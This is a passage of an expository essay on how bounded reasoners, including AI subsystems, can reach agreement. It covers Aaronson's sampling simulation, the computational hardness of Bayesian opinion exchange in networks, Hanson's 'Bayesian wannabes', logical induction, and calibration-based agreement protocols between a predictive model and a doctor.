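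For example, suppose the noise can reach 0.1, Alice announces 0.60, and Bob has drawn only three states. The software crashes in two of them, so his estimate before her message was 2/3.

| Bob's sampled state | Does the software crash? | Alice's estimate in this state | Weight after hearing 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| 2 | No | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.30 | 0 |

Bob's new estimate is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. The weights fall gradually to zero as Alice's supposed estimate gets further from 0.60. If the noise were spread evenly instead, a state would have full weight up to the edge of the range and none beyond it, so a tiny change in Alice's supposed estimate could again determine whether Bob counts that state.

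Aaronson's test is whether a referee could tell bounded reasoners simulating the noisy protocol from ideal Bayesians following it. The referee has unlimited computing power and sees both the true state and the whole conversation. Aaronson proves that with a large enough *K*, the referee's advantage can be as small as one likes. It follows that Alice couldn't tell whether Bob was bounded even if she had unlimited computing power, and that knowing would hardly change what she said.

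### What the simulation costs

The tree has to be enormous. If, given what Bob knew, Alice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending her message, he would need about a thousand samples to find one state in which she would have sent it. These small probabilities multiply over a long conversation, and errors at the bottom of the tree can grow as they move up. In Aaronson's proof, *K* is exponential in the square of the number of messages, *R*, and the tree contains about *K*ᴿ states, which is exponential in *R*³. Since *R* is about 2/(δε²), the computation required is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶).

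The number of samples does not depend on *n*, but its exponent grows with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion for ε = δ = 0.1. The constants in Aaronson's formula raise the exponent to about 69 billion, so the number of samples has some 30 billion digits. Even for ε = δ = 1/2, he calculates that the reasoners would use the two abilities more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ times.

Alice and Bob would do far less work by sharing their evidence. In this model the state consists of Alice's *n* bits and Bob's *n* bits, so once they have exchanged all 2*n*, each can evaluate the quantity exactly. For ε = δ = 0.1, the simulation would save work only if *n* had about 30 billion digits.

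Aaronson accepts that the procedure is impractical, but conjectures that the exponent could be reduced to something like 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). For ε = δ = 0.1, these exponents are a million and a thousand, and even the smaller one would require a number of samples with over 400 digits. He also argues that real reasoners can probably sample, to some extent, from states consistent with what they have heard, which would avoid much of the wasted sampling. His theorem shows that the amount of evidence is not in itself a barrier to agreement, but it doesn't give two AI subsystems a procedure they could run in practice.

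The theorem also assumes that the reasoners can sample, and *Tractable Agreement Protocols* points out that sampling may itself be computationally hard. An obvious method is to draw a state from the prior, work out what evidence it would have produced, and keep the state if that evidence matches the real evidence. With 30 bits of evidence and every pattern equally likely, Alice would need about a billion tries for each match.

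Liu (2026) asks, in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, whether a single reasoner can choose well in polynomial time if it knows exactly how a signal is generated but has no table of its probabilities. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and NP is the class where a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. If so, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee, after every signal, a better result than the reasoner could guarantee by ignoring the signal. This holds even when only two signals are possible. Aaronson's reasoners may therefore face an intractable problem before they exchange their first message. Sampling does work if there are few enough possible signals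 and the reasoner can accept a good approximate result on average.

### Networks of Bayesians

In a network, the messages themselves can make the problem intractable. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies agents who want to know whether a statement is true. Each agent has at most one private signal, and in every round it tells its neighbours whether it considers "true" or "false" more likely. Everyone knows the layout of the network and the reliability of each signal. For the first two rounds, the agents only have to add up evidence. After that, announcements from different neighbours may rest on the same signals, and an agent has to work out the overlap.

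The paper proves that it is PSPACE-hard for an agent even to tell whether its posterior should be almost 0 or almost 1. These two values are far apart, and adding a little noise would not make the problem easier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

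We can prove that a problem is hard by showing that solving it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. This is called a reduction, and *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler example of one. The problem already known to be hard concerns a map of towns joined by roads, on which we have to select towns so that every road has a selected town at one end or both. It is NP-hard to tell maps where 85% of the towns are enough from maps where at least 99.9% are needed.

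The reduction turns the map into a network with one agent for each town and one for each road. Each town agent receives a signal of 1 with probability 0.4 if the statement is true and 0.3 if it is false. Each road agent hears the signals of the towns at its two ends and announces "true" if at least one is a 1. An observer who hears "true" from every road agent can infer that the towns with a 1 cover every road, but not how many of them there are. If covering every road takes at least 99.9% of the towns, then at least that share had a 1, which is strong evidence for "true". If 85% of the towns are enough, smaller covering sets are so much more probable than larger ones that the share with a 1 is almost certainly below 99.8%, and the evidence is slightly weaker.

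Another agent provides evidence for "false" whose strength is between these two levels. With 100,000 towns, the correct odds then favour "true" if the map needs 99.9% of its towns and "false" if 85% are enough, by at least about four billion to one in either case. An observer who could quickly work out which answer the odds favour could quickly solve the map problem.

The PSPACE proof uses a game in which two players take turns setting the variables in a logical formula, one trying to make it true and the other trying to make it false. Deciding which player can force a win is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Private signals stand for the moves, and one observer sees all of them except the last block. The proof sets the signal probabilities so that a single winning choice for that block would outweigh all the losing ones, so she is almost certain of "true" if a winning choice exists and of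 "false" otherwise.

The next observer sees one block fewer. Extra agents connect him to the previous observer without revealing her conclusion, and they reverse the weights, so that a single successful move by the opponent makes him almost certain of "false". The construction keeps adding observers until the last one sees no moves. This last observer's posterior is close to 1 if the player who wants "true" can force a win, and close to 0 otherwise.

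The PSPACE result is about agents who announce only which answer they favour. For agents who announce their full probabilities, the 2017 paper proves that distinguishing a posterior near 0 from one near 1 is NP-hard.

"Hard" here means that there is no polynomial-time method unless P = PSPACE. OpenAI's machine-checked proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false therefore does not affect the result. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses that proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Under the hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes exponential time. The proof shows that 3-SAT has a faster method, but not that it has a polynomial-time one, and whether P equals NP remains open. P and PSPACE could differ even if P and NP were equal.

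### How both results can be true

Hązła and colleagues left open how their results fit with Aaronson's. The number of messages explains much of the difference. In their networks, sampling from the initial evidence is easy, because an agent can pick "true" or "false" with the right probability and then draw everyone else's signal separately. Finding signals that fit the announcements is harder. The observer of the road agents hears one announcement for each road, and the chance that all of them are "true" shrinks exponentially as the map grows, so drawing samples and discarding those that don't fit would take exponentially many samples. Aaronson's two reasoners avoid this because the number of messages they need is bounded, however much evidence they have.

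Two reasoners can also face hard problems, but Aaronson treats these as part of sampling, which he assumes the reasoners can already do. If Alice's evidence amounted to a difficult puzzle, she might have to solve it to draw even one state consistent with that evidence, and this would count as a single sampling step in his model.

The results also cover different cases. Aaronson's guarantee is an average over the prior, so his simulation may fail in rare states. Hązła and colleagues prove hardness in the worst case, for specially built networks and signal patterns with exponentially small probability. They leave open whether such reasoning is hard for signals that are reasonably likely to occur.

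### Cases that stay tractable

Some networks are easy to reason about. In what Hązła and colleagues call a transitive network, each agent directly observes everyone who influences its neighbours, so it has no hidden sources to reconstruct. For 20 agents with two possible signals each, their general method takes on the order of 10¹⁵ steps, while their method for transitive networks takes about 6,400, ignoring constant factors. The general method is also manageable if the number of agents who can influence any one agent stays below a fixed limit as the network grows.

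Agents who announce full probabilities can also update quickly when the network is a tree in which reports travel only towards the root. Evidence from each source then arrives by a single route, so an agent can add up what is new in each report. This fails when evidence from one source arrives by several routes. Suppose one neighbour's report combines evidence from Ann and Ben, and another's combines evidence from Ben and Carol. An agent who receives both reports can't add them without counting Ben's evidence twice. A direct link to Ben solves this problem. Designers of a system with many subsystems could therefore greatly reduce computation by choosing which subsystems report to which.

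*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses sampling trees for larger groups of people and AI systems that must first construct a common prior. It assigns separate costs to samples from people and samples from AI systems.

Two reasoners with a common goal can also look for any short conversation that leads to a good decision, instead of imitating ideal Bayesians. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* proves that if such a conversation exists, an algorithm can find one nearly as good. The algorithm sorts each reasoner's possible observations into classes, chosen so that treating the members of a class alike makes little difference to any short conversation. Each reasoner then tells the other only which class its observation belongs to.

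If *c* is the smallest number of bits that could achieve the target result, the length of the new conversation may be exponential in *c*, but it does not depend on the number of possible observations. The paper also proves that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method for finding perfect protocols can avoid this exponential growth in general. The running time is polynomial in the number of possible observations, not in the number of bits of evidence, and 30 bits allow about a billion observations.

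## Reasoners who know that their calculations may be wrong

The reasoners in Aaronson's simulation make random errors, which shrink as they draw more samples. When Aumann noted that people may suspect each other of miscalculating, he meant systematic biases rather than slips in arithmetic. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may also disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already believe. If Alice suspects Bob of such a bias, she can accept that his estimate is honest and still have a reason to keep her own.

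### Hanson's theorem

In his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, Hanson asked what such reasoners could disagree about. He called them "Bayesian wannabes". They share a prior and want to be ideal Bayesians, but lack the computing power. A wannabe's estimate is the ideal Bayesian estimate plus an error, which can be almost any size and can differ between states of the world.

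Alice's average error is her error averaged over a set of states, weighted by the prior. She has self-respect if she estimates that her own average error is about zero. This is a mild requirement, because if she thought her estimates were 0.05 too high on average, she could subtract 0.05 from all of them. Hanson proves that the adjustment with the smallest average squared error always brings the average error to zero. Finally, Alice is savvy if her beliefs are consistent with a simple arithmetical link between her average error, Bob's, and the size of their disagreement.

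The argument is easiest to follow when nothing is approximate. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.5.

1. Let S be the set of states that Aumann's zigzag produces. Alice's estimate is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.5 throughout S.
2. As in Aumann's proof, the ideal estimates that Alice and Bob should have reached have the same average over S.
3. The actual estimates differ by 0.2 and the ideal ones don't differ on average, so Alice's average error must be 0.2 higher than Bob's.
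4. Alice puts her own average error at zero. If she is savvy, she must put Bob's at −0.2.
5. Bob puts his own average error at zero.
6. They therefore disagree by 0.2 about Bob's average error.

Both may be wrong about this. If the ideal estimates average 0.6, Alice is 0.1 too high and Bob is 0.1 too low.

Bob's average error doesn't depend on which state is true, so anyone with enough computing power could work it out from the prior and a full description of how Bob reasons, without seeing the evidence. Hanson concludes that disagreements between savvy wannabes with a common prior always involve a disagreement about computation.

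His example of a purely computational disagreement is a gold coin whose size and price per unit of volume everyone knows. Suppose the radius is 10 millimetres, the thickness is 2 millimetres and gold costs $2.50 per cubic millimetre. If Alice uses 3.14 for π and Bob uses 3.15, she values the coin at $1,570 and he values it at $1,575. Each may know exactly what the other did, and neither has any private information.

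The full theorem doesn't need common knowledge. It has eight adjustable margins, which allow the two reasoners to be slightly unsure that they disagree, slightly inaccurate about when they do, or slightly short of full self-respect. The guaranteed disagreement about average error shrinks as these margins grow, and if the initial disagreement is small, the theorem may not guarantee any.

### Can private information explain a disagreement?

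Once two people's estimates are common knowledge, Hanson's theorem makes it hard for them to defend a disagreement by saying, as people often do, that one has seen something the other hasn't. Suppose Alice has seen a report that Bob hasn't, and her estimate is higher than his. Bob knows that her estimate reflects everything she has seen, so he can raise his own. If he still says 0.5, and Alice knows that he has heard her, she can't attribute the remaining gap to the report alone. She has to believe that Bob gives too little weight to estimates like hers, or makes some other error that lowers his answers on average.

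That belief could itself depend on private information. For example, Alice may have watched Bob make a hundred forecasts and noticed that most were too low. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from this about Bob's average error, having already calculated it, but a bounded reasoner can use a track record to estimate the error with less computation. The final version of the theorem, in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), addresses part of this objection. In this version, the two also agree that one reasoner's estimate of the average error is the same in every state, so that reasoner's private evidence cannot have influenced it.

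The theorem doesn't show that one of the two reasoners must be irrational. Hanson leaves open whether they can rationally keep disagreeing about a computation, though he suspects that they are missing a bargain in which they settle on an intermediate estimate, one pays the other, and both expect to gain.

### Two subsystems with unequal budgets

Suppose two subsystems estimate the probability that a plan will succeed. They have the same model of the world, and each runs it with its own random numbers and counts the successes. The small subsystem has enough compute for 100 runs and the large one for 10,000. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* runs and a true probability *p*. Near *p* = 0.5, this is 0.05 for the small subsystem and 0.005 for the large one.

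The small subsystem gets 58 successes in 100 trials and estimates 0.58, while the large one gets 5,030 in 10,000 and estimates 0.503. Random errors alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight.

If both know the budgets and trust the method, each should weight an estimate by one over the square of its standard error. The weights are 400 and 40,000, so the large subsystem's estimate counts a hundred times as much. This is the same as pooling the runs, which gives 5,088 successes in 10,100, or about 0.504. The small subsystem moves down by 0.076 and the large one moves up by less than 0.001. They agree after one exchange, like Alice and Bob with their coin tosses when each knew how many the other had seen. (If the small subsystem's runs were simply the first hundred of the large one's, its estimate would add nothing, and both should settle on 0.503.)

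The weights are less lopsided when reasoners keep receiving new evidence and making new calculation errors. *A Model Disagreement* describes two reasoners who take turns reporting an estimate, each remembering only the last two reports and its own latest clue. If neither made errors, each would ignore its own previous report and add its latest clue to the other's last report. Suppose instead that their clues are equally informative, but B's errors have four times the variance of A's. After ten reports, A gives a weight of 0.67 to its own last report and 0.32 to B's, while B gives 0.17 to its own and 0.51 to A's. B defers more because it is less accurate, but A still gives B's report some weight because B has seen clues that A hasn't.

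Bias is harder to deal with than random error. Suppose each subsystem speeds up the simulation with its own shortcuts, which can shift its estimate up or down, typically by 0.1. If the small subsystem allows for this bias in the large one's estimate but not in its own, it should assign the large one's estimate a variance of 0.1² + 0.005², or 0.010025. The weight of that estimate falls from 40,000 to about 100, against 400 for the small subsystem's own. The small subsystem therefore moves only a fifth of the way toward the large one's estimate, to 0.565. The large subsystem, allowing for bias only in the small one's estimate, hardly moves.

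| What the subsystems assume | Small subsystem's new estimate | Large subsystem's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are random | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Both methods may be biased, independently and to the same degree | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| Only the other's method may be biased | 0.565 | 0.503 |

Possible bias doesn't stop the two subsystems from agreeing if they have the same doubts about both methods. The gap of about 0.06 in the last row remains because each assumes that its own method is unbiased. Another exchange of estimates won't close the gap, since each could have predicted the other's new estimate. As Hanson's theorem requires, the two now disagree about an average error. The small subsystem believes that the large one's method gives answers about 0.06 too low on average, while the large one believes that its own method is unbiased.

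More computing can make this worse. If the large subsystem did a million runs, the small one would still give the large one's estimate a weight of only 20%, because extra runs don't remove a bias. If the small one also had 10,000 runs, it would trust its own result even more and give the large one's estimate a weight of about 0.25%. Using the computing time to test both methods on problems with known answers would be more useful.

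In *Are disagreements honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) attribute typical human disagreements partly to this kind of exemption, in which each person assumes in his prior that he reasons better than others. They point out that people disapprove of such priors when criticising others.

### Uncertainty that only computing can resolve

The bias of a shortcut is a mathematical fact, at least when we measure it against the shared model's exact answer. It follows from the code, and the two subsystems are uncertain about it only because they haven't done the calculation. The exact probability in the simulation example is the same kind of fact.

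*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty about the world. Suppose we know what program a computer is running but not what it will output. We may be uncertain because the input came from a coin toss that we didn't see, and no amount of thought will tell us how the coin landed. Or we may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, for example if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. This second kind of uncertainty is logical, and we can resolve it by thinking for longer, without observing anything new.

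Standard probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, and a conclusion must be at least as probable as the facts that imply it. An ideal Bayesian is therefore as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In Aumann's framework, as usually understood, the digit is the same in every state, so two ideal reasoners both know it and can't disagree about it. Two real subsystems can easily disagree, because one may have computed the digit while the other sensibly assigns a 10% probability to its being a 7.

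### What logical induction guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners who know that their calculations may be wrong. A theorem prover slowly produces proofs, and every day the reasoner assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language. Each probability serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited loss.

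They also found an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it combines the trades of a growing list of possible traders, each with a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the combination can make at most a tiny profit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve requirements for good reasoning about mathematics. They designed logical inductors to meet only two of these, that they be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow.

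As a result, every probability a logical inductor assigns eventually settles down. Suppose the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high one and repeat, making at least 20 cents each time without ever owning more than one share. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices can't behave this way.

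Similar arguments show that the final probabilities are consistent with one another. Statements that can be proved from the axioms end up with probability 1, those that can be refuted end up with probability 0, and those that the axioms can't settle end up strictly in between. If there is no fast way to predict the digits of π, a logical inductor also learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular digit being 7, long before the theorem prover reaches that digit.

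Two logical inductors with the same axioms must eventually agree about everything those axioms prove or refute, even if their methods differ and they never communicate. This is stronger than Aumann's theorem in one way, because they agree on the truth. But the logical induction criterion doesn't fix the final probability of a statement that the axioms can't settle, so the two may disagree about such statements forever.

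Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's probabilities on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Two logical inductors could therefore disagree by any amount tomorrow, or for the next million days.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any provable statement and any margin, and compute a day after which the statement's probability would stay within that margin of 1. To find out whether a statement is provable, we could search for a proof and, at the same time, try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the computed one when the probability is still too low. If the statement is provable, the first search finds a proof. If not, its final probability is below 1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. We could then decide whether any given statement is provable, which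 no program can do.

The paper leaves open the trade-off between computing time and speed of convergence, and describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on.

A more useful result applies to subsystems that differ only in budget. Logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. If the small subsystem runs the same algorithm on the same theorems as the large one but has completed fewer days, it would eventually reach the large one's probability itself, so it has a reason to adopt that probability now. But this trust also develops only over time, with no useful bound on how long it takes, and it doesn't extend to a subsystem that runs a different algorithm.

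### Reasoners who don't know what they don't know

A bounded reasoner may also not know what it knows. Aumann's partitions rule this out because they follow from three assumptions: whatever a reasoner knows is true, it knows what it knows, and it knows what it doesn't know. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that the theorem still holds without the last assumption.

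Suppose an alarm rings whenever a server fails. When it rings, Alice knows the server has failed. When it doesn't, she doesn't notice the silence and thinks the server may or may not have failed. The set of states she considers possible when the alarm rings lies inside the set she considers possible when it is silent, so her sets overlap and don't form a partition.

The averaging in Aumann's proof can still work, because Samet's other assumptions allow only certain overlaps. Suppose one of Alice's sets contains ten equally likely states, four of them in the event, and a smaller set inside it contains five states, two of them in the event. Her posterior is 0.4 in both cases. The other five states must contain the remaining two in the event, so the share there is also 0.4. We can therefore divide the states into non-overlapping pieces with the same share and average over them as Aumann does.

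This fails for Clarisse, the observer in Lederman's example who can't distinguish similar heights. When the height is 10 centimetres, she knows that it isn't 11 but doesn't know that she knows this. The sets of heights she can't rule out therefore overlap in a way that doesn't leave pieces with equal shares.

Samet also explains why limited computing can keep reasoners from knowing what they don't know. Suppose a reasoner can only know statements up to some level of complexity, and a hypothesis is above that level. The statement "I don't know whether this hypothesis is true" is at least as complex as the hypothesis, so the reasoner can't know that either. But "I know that I know it" need not be more complex than "I know it", so the reasoner can still know what it knows.

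Samet's result holds even without the assumption that knowledge is always true, provided that the prior gives zero probability to states where someone "knows" a falsehood and that every reasoner always considers at least one state possible. His reasoners don't have to know every logical truth, and the only law of logic his states must obey is that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. A particular digit of π could therefore be 7 in one state and 3 in another, which lets an agreement theorem cover logical uncertainty. The reasoners still have to share a prior over these states and calculate their posteriors from it exactly, so his result doesn't cover the errors that Hanson studied.

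### Unequal computing power in games

Li and Deng (2025) concluded in *Will AI Trade?* that AI agents with common beliefs may be less stable when their computing power is identical than when it differs slightly. They started from the no-trade theorem, which builds on Aumann's result. Under this theorem, rational agents with a common prior should not trade on private information, because an offer to trade reveals enough about the offerer's information to make the other side decline.

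In Li and Deng's model, each of two players commits in advance to a sequence of actions that repeats forever. A player's computing power is the length of the part that repeats. Li and Deng illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match, and the second wins 1 if they don't.

Suppose the first player repeats heads, tails and the second repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, every action in one pattern meets every action in the other exactly once, and each player wins three times. Always choosing tails would raise the first player's average payoff only from 1/2 to 2/3. As the patterns get longer, players whose pattern lengths are close but never equal can find strategies for which the most either could gain by switching shrinks to zero. Li and Deng prove that this holds for every finite two-player game.

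If the patterns have the same length, each action always meets the same opposing action. One player wins at most half the rounds and could win every round by switching to the right pattern. That player can therefore always gain at least 1/2, so the players never reach a stable outcome. If players may use less than their full computing power, no outcome of Matching Pennies is stable, whatever their limits, because one of them can always gain at least 1/3.

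The result concerns strategies more than beliefs. The players have no private information and no conflicting estimates. "Trade" in this model means only that at least one player always has a reason to change strategy. The instability also depends on opposed interests. If both players received the same payoff, they could repeat the best pair of actions forever, and neither could gain by changing, however similar their computing power.

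## Learning systems that are calibrated but have no prior

When two subsystems suspect each other of bias, their estimates alone can't show which is right. A track record can, if they face many similar cases and learn the outcomes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth, uses track records in place of a common prior. Its main example is a predictive model and a doctor who have different information about the same patients. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has treated, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two have no obvious shared prior, and neither could do exact Bayesian updating.

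### One day's conversation

Each day, the model predicts a new patient's risk from its data, the doctor replies with another prediction, and they take turns until two successive predictions differ by less than ε. The table shows a conversation about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with ε = 0.05. The numbers come from a conference tutorial by Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*.

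| Round | Speaker | Predicted risk of sepsis | Gap from the previous prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 10% | |
| 2 | Doctor | 95% | 85 points |
| 3 | Model | 35% | 60 points |
| 4 | Doctor | 68% | 33 points |
| 5 | Model | 65% | 3 points |

They stop after round 5 and adopt 65%. Neither has described any evidence. When the day ends, both learn whether the patient developed sepsis and can use the outcome to adjust later predictions.

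### Conversation calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Conversation calibration applies this test separately for each prediction that the forecaster might just have heard. Take all the days on which a party predicted *v* in round *k* after hearing *v′* in round *k* − 1. Over those days,

Σ (*v* − *y*) = 0,

where *y* is 1 if that day's patient developed sepsis and 0 if not. The party's predictions must therefore be right on average, given its own current prediction and the other party's last one.

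Suppose the model predicts 65% in round 5 on 200 days. On 100 of those days the doctor had just said 80%, and 80 of the patients developed sepsis. On the other 100 the doctor had just said 50%, and 50 patients did. The model is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because 130 of the 200 patients, or 65%, developed sepsis, but it isn't conversation-calibrated, because it should have predicted 80% on the first 100 days and 50% on the others.

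An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies conversation calibration whatever the other party does. Its estimates are also unbiased given all of its own evidence and everything both parties have said, which is far more than a track record could establish. If the parties round their predictions to ten levels, a five-round conversation can go 100,000 different ways, and each would need its own record. Conversation calibration depends only on the last two predictions, so it needs records for only 100 combinations per round.

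The condition doesn't refer to a prior, and the guarantees hold even if an adversary picks the patients and outcomes. Anyone with the transcripts and outcomes can check whether a party meets the condition. The subsystems in the simulation example could not settle their disagreement because each assumed that only the other's method was biased. With enough known outcomes, at least one of them would fail this check.

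### Converting an existing model

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* gives a way to convert any existing predictor without retraining it:

1. In round 1, the model announces its usual prediction.
2. For each later round, it keeps a separate record for each range of the doctor's last prediction. One record might cover every day on which the doctor said 90% to 100% in round 2.
3. A simple calibration algorithm produces the model's next prediction from the past outcomes in the matching record.
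4. When the day's outcome arrives, the model adds it to every record it used that day.

The calibration algorithm chooses from a grid of possible predictions and tracks whether those at each point have been too high or too low. A prediction of 0 can't be too high and a prediction of 1 can't be too low, so there must be two neighbouring points where the lower one has not been too high and the upper one has not been too low. The algorithm predicts either of them. If the patient develops sepsis, it records the case at the upper point, and otherwise at the lower one. Either way, this pushes that point's accumulated error back towards zero. After *T* cases, changing the predictions by a total of at most 2√*T* + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated. For 10,000 cases this is 201, or about 0.02 per prediction.

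A weakness of the conversion is that after round 1 the model's messages depend only on the doctor's last number and past outcomes, and no longer on the patient's data. Suppose the model's first prediction is always correct, but the doctor ignores it and always replies 50%. If half of all patients develop sepsis, the model will also predict 50%, based on its record of outcomes after that reply. The two then agree on a much worse estimate than the model's first one.

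The agreement theorem doesn't cover this case, because a doctor who ignores the model isn't conversation-calibrated. But a converted predictor in the doctor's role could also ignore the model, because its first message comes straight from the old predictor. The paper's claim that two converted predictors end up at least as accurate as either one therefore needs an extra step, in which the second speaker also calibrates its first reply.

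One remedy is to keep a separate record for each combination of a party's own original prediction and the other party's last one. The tutorial by Collina and colleagues explains why splitting records by the original prediction does no harm. The original predictor gives every patient in such a group the same number, say 70%. The single number with the lowest squared error is the share of the group that develops sepsis. A calibrated replacement has a squared error at least as low as that number's, apart from the errors it makes while learning.

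*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) goes further and requires each party to keep using its own data in every round. Over the days with the same pair of successive predictions, the party must be at least as accurate as every member of a chosen class of predictors that use its data. This condition implies conversation calibration if the class includes constant predictors.

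### How quickly they agree

If both parties are conversation-calibrated and see enough cases, they agree within ε on all but a fraction δ of days, after at most about 1/(ε²δ) rounds. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is 1,000 rounds, the same as Aaronson's bound for ideal Bayesians. For a finite number of cases, the bound is twice as large.

The proof tracks the average squared error of the predictions from one round to the next. Suppose that on 100 days the model predicts 40% and the doctor then says 60%. The doctor is conversation-calibrated, so 60 of these patients must develop sepsis. The doctor's squared errors add up to 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² = 24, and the model's add up to 60 × 0.6² + 40 × 0.4² = 28. The difference is 4, which is 100 times the square of the 0.2 gap between the predictions.

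So if the parties still differ by at least ε on more than a share δ of days, the latest round must have lowered the average squared error by more than ε²δ. The error is at most 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. As with ideal Bayesians, a limit of 1,000 rounds falls to 250 if the opening predictions are at least as accurate as always saying 50%.

Longer conversations also guarantee a larger gain in accuracy. With ε = δ = 0.1, every round that leaves more than a tenth of the conversations unfinished lowers the average squared error by at least 0.001, so 50 such rounds lower it by at least 0.05.

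The limit can't be much lower in general. Ideal Bayesians are conversation-calibrated, so Aaronson's chain of coin flips, in which every message creates a new disagreement, is also an example of slow agreement between conversation-calibrated systems.

If each prediction covers *d* quantities, such as the risks of several complications, the limit becomes *d*/(ε²δ), because the total squared error can start as high as *d*.

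### Exchanging recommendations

In another version of the protocol, the parties exchange only the action that each expects to be best, judged by a measure of success that both know. A doctor, for example, may prefer to suggest a treatment rather than list probabilities. The parties agree when each expects the other's action to score within ε of its own on that measure. Subsystems with a common goal would already have such a measure.

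The calibration condition now depends on pairs of actions. Among the days on which the model recommended surgery and the doctor then recommended antibiotics, the doctor's forecasts must be right on average. Suppose those forecasts give antibiotics an average value of 0.7 and surgery 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the value of an action is linear in the forecast, as expected values are, then antibiotics really would have been better by 0.2 on average, so the gain equals the gap rather than its square. Each round in which a share δ of days still has a gap of at least ε therefore adds at least εδ to the average result, which cannot exceed 1, so there can be only about 1/(εδ) such rounds.

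| What the parties exchange | Limit on rounds | For ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| Predictions of ten quantities | 10/(ε²δ) | 10,000 |
| Recommended actions, for any number of quantities | 1/(εδ) | 100 |

The values of ε for probabilities and actions aren't directly comparable. For probabilities, 0.1 is a gap of 10 percentage points, while for actions it is a tenth of the difference between the best and worst possible results. Two parties could agree on antibiotics while one puts the risk of infection at 60% and the other at 95%. The limit also applies to the number of messages, requires only approximate agreement and allows some failures, so it is compatible with the earlier result that exchanges of recommendations can use arbitrarily many bits.

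Recommendations can also produce agreement too soon. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this with a chain of coin flips like Aaronson's. Alice sees flips *b*₁ and *b*₃, Bob sees *b*₂, and each flip is +1 or −1. The probability that action 1 is correct is

0.5 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃,

and otherwise action 0 is correct. Suppose the flips are +1, −1 and +1. If they exchange probabilities, Alice says 0.70, Bob says 0.55 and Alice says 0.45, so they end up choosing action 0. If they exchange only actions, Alice recommends action 1 and Bob agrees, since 0.55 is still above one half. Bob would have agreed whatever his flip was, so Alice learns nothing from his reply and they stay with action 1. They end up with the worse action in a quarter of all cases.

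### More than two parties

With many parties, one acts as a hub. The hub must be conversation-calibrated with respect to each of the others separately, and the others only with respect to the hub. Once every party's prediction is within ε/2 of the hub's, any two parties' predictions are within ε of each other. Calibrating in pairs avoids keeping a record for every combination of all the parties' predictions. With 50 parties and ten prediction levels, the hub would track 49 × 10 × 10 = 4,900 combinations per round, whereas the other parties' joint predictions could take 10⁴⁹ forms.

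The paper gives a limit of 2*n*/(ε²δ) messages for *n* parties. But the improvement in its proof happens once per cycle, after every party has spoken, so the proof supports only a weaker limit of about 4*n*/(ε²δ) full cycles. For 50 parties and ε = δ = 0.1, this is 200,000 cycles, or ten million messages.

### How many cases it takes

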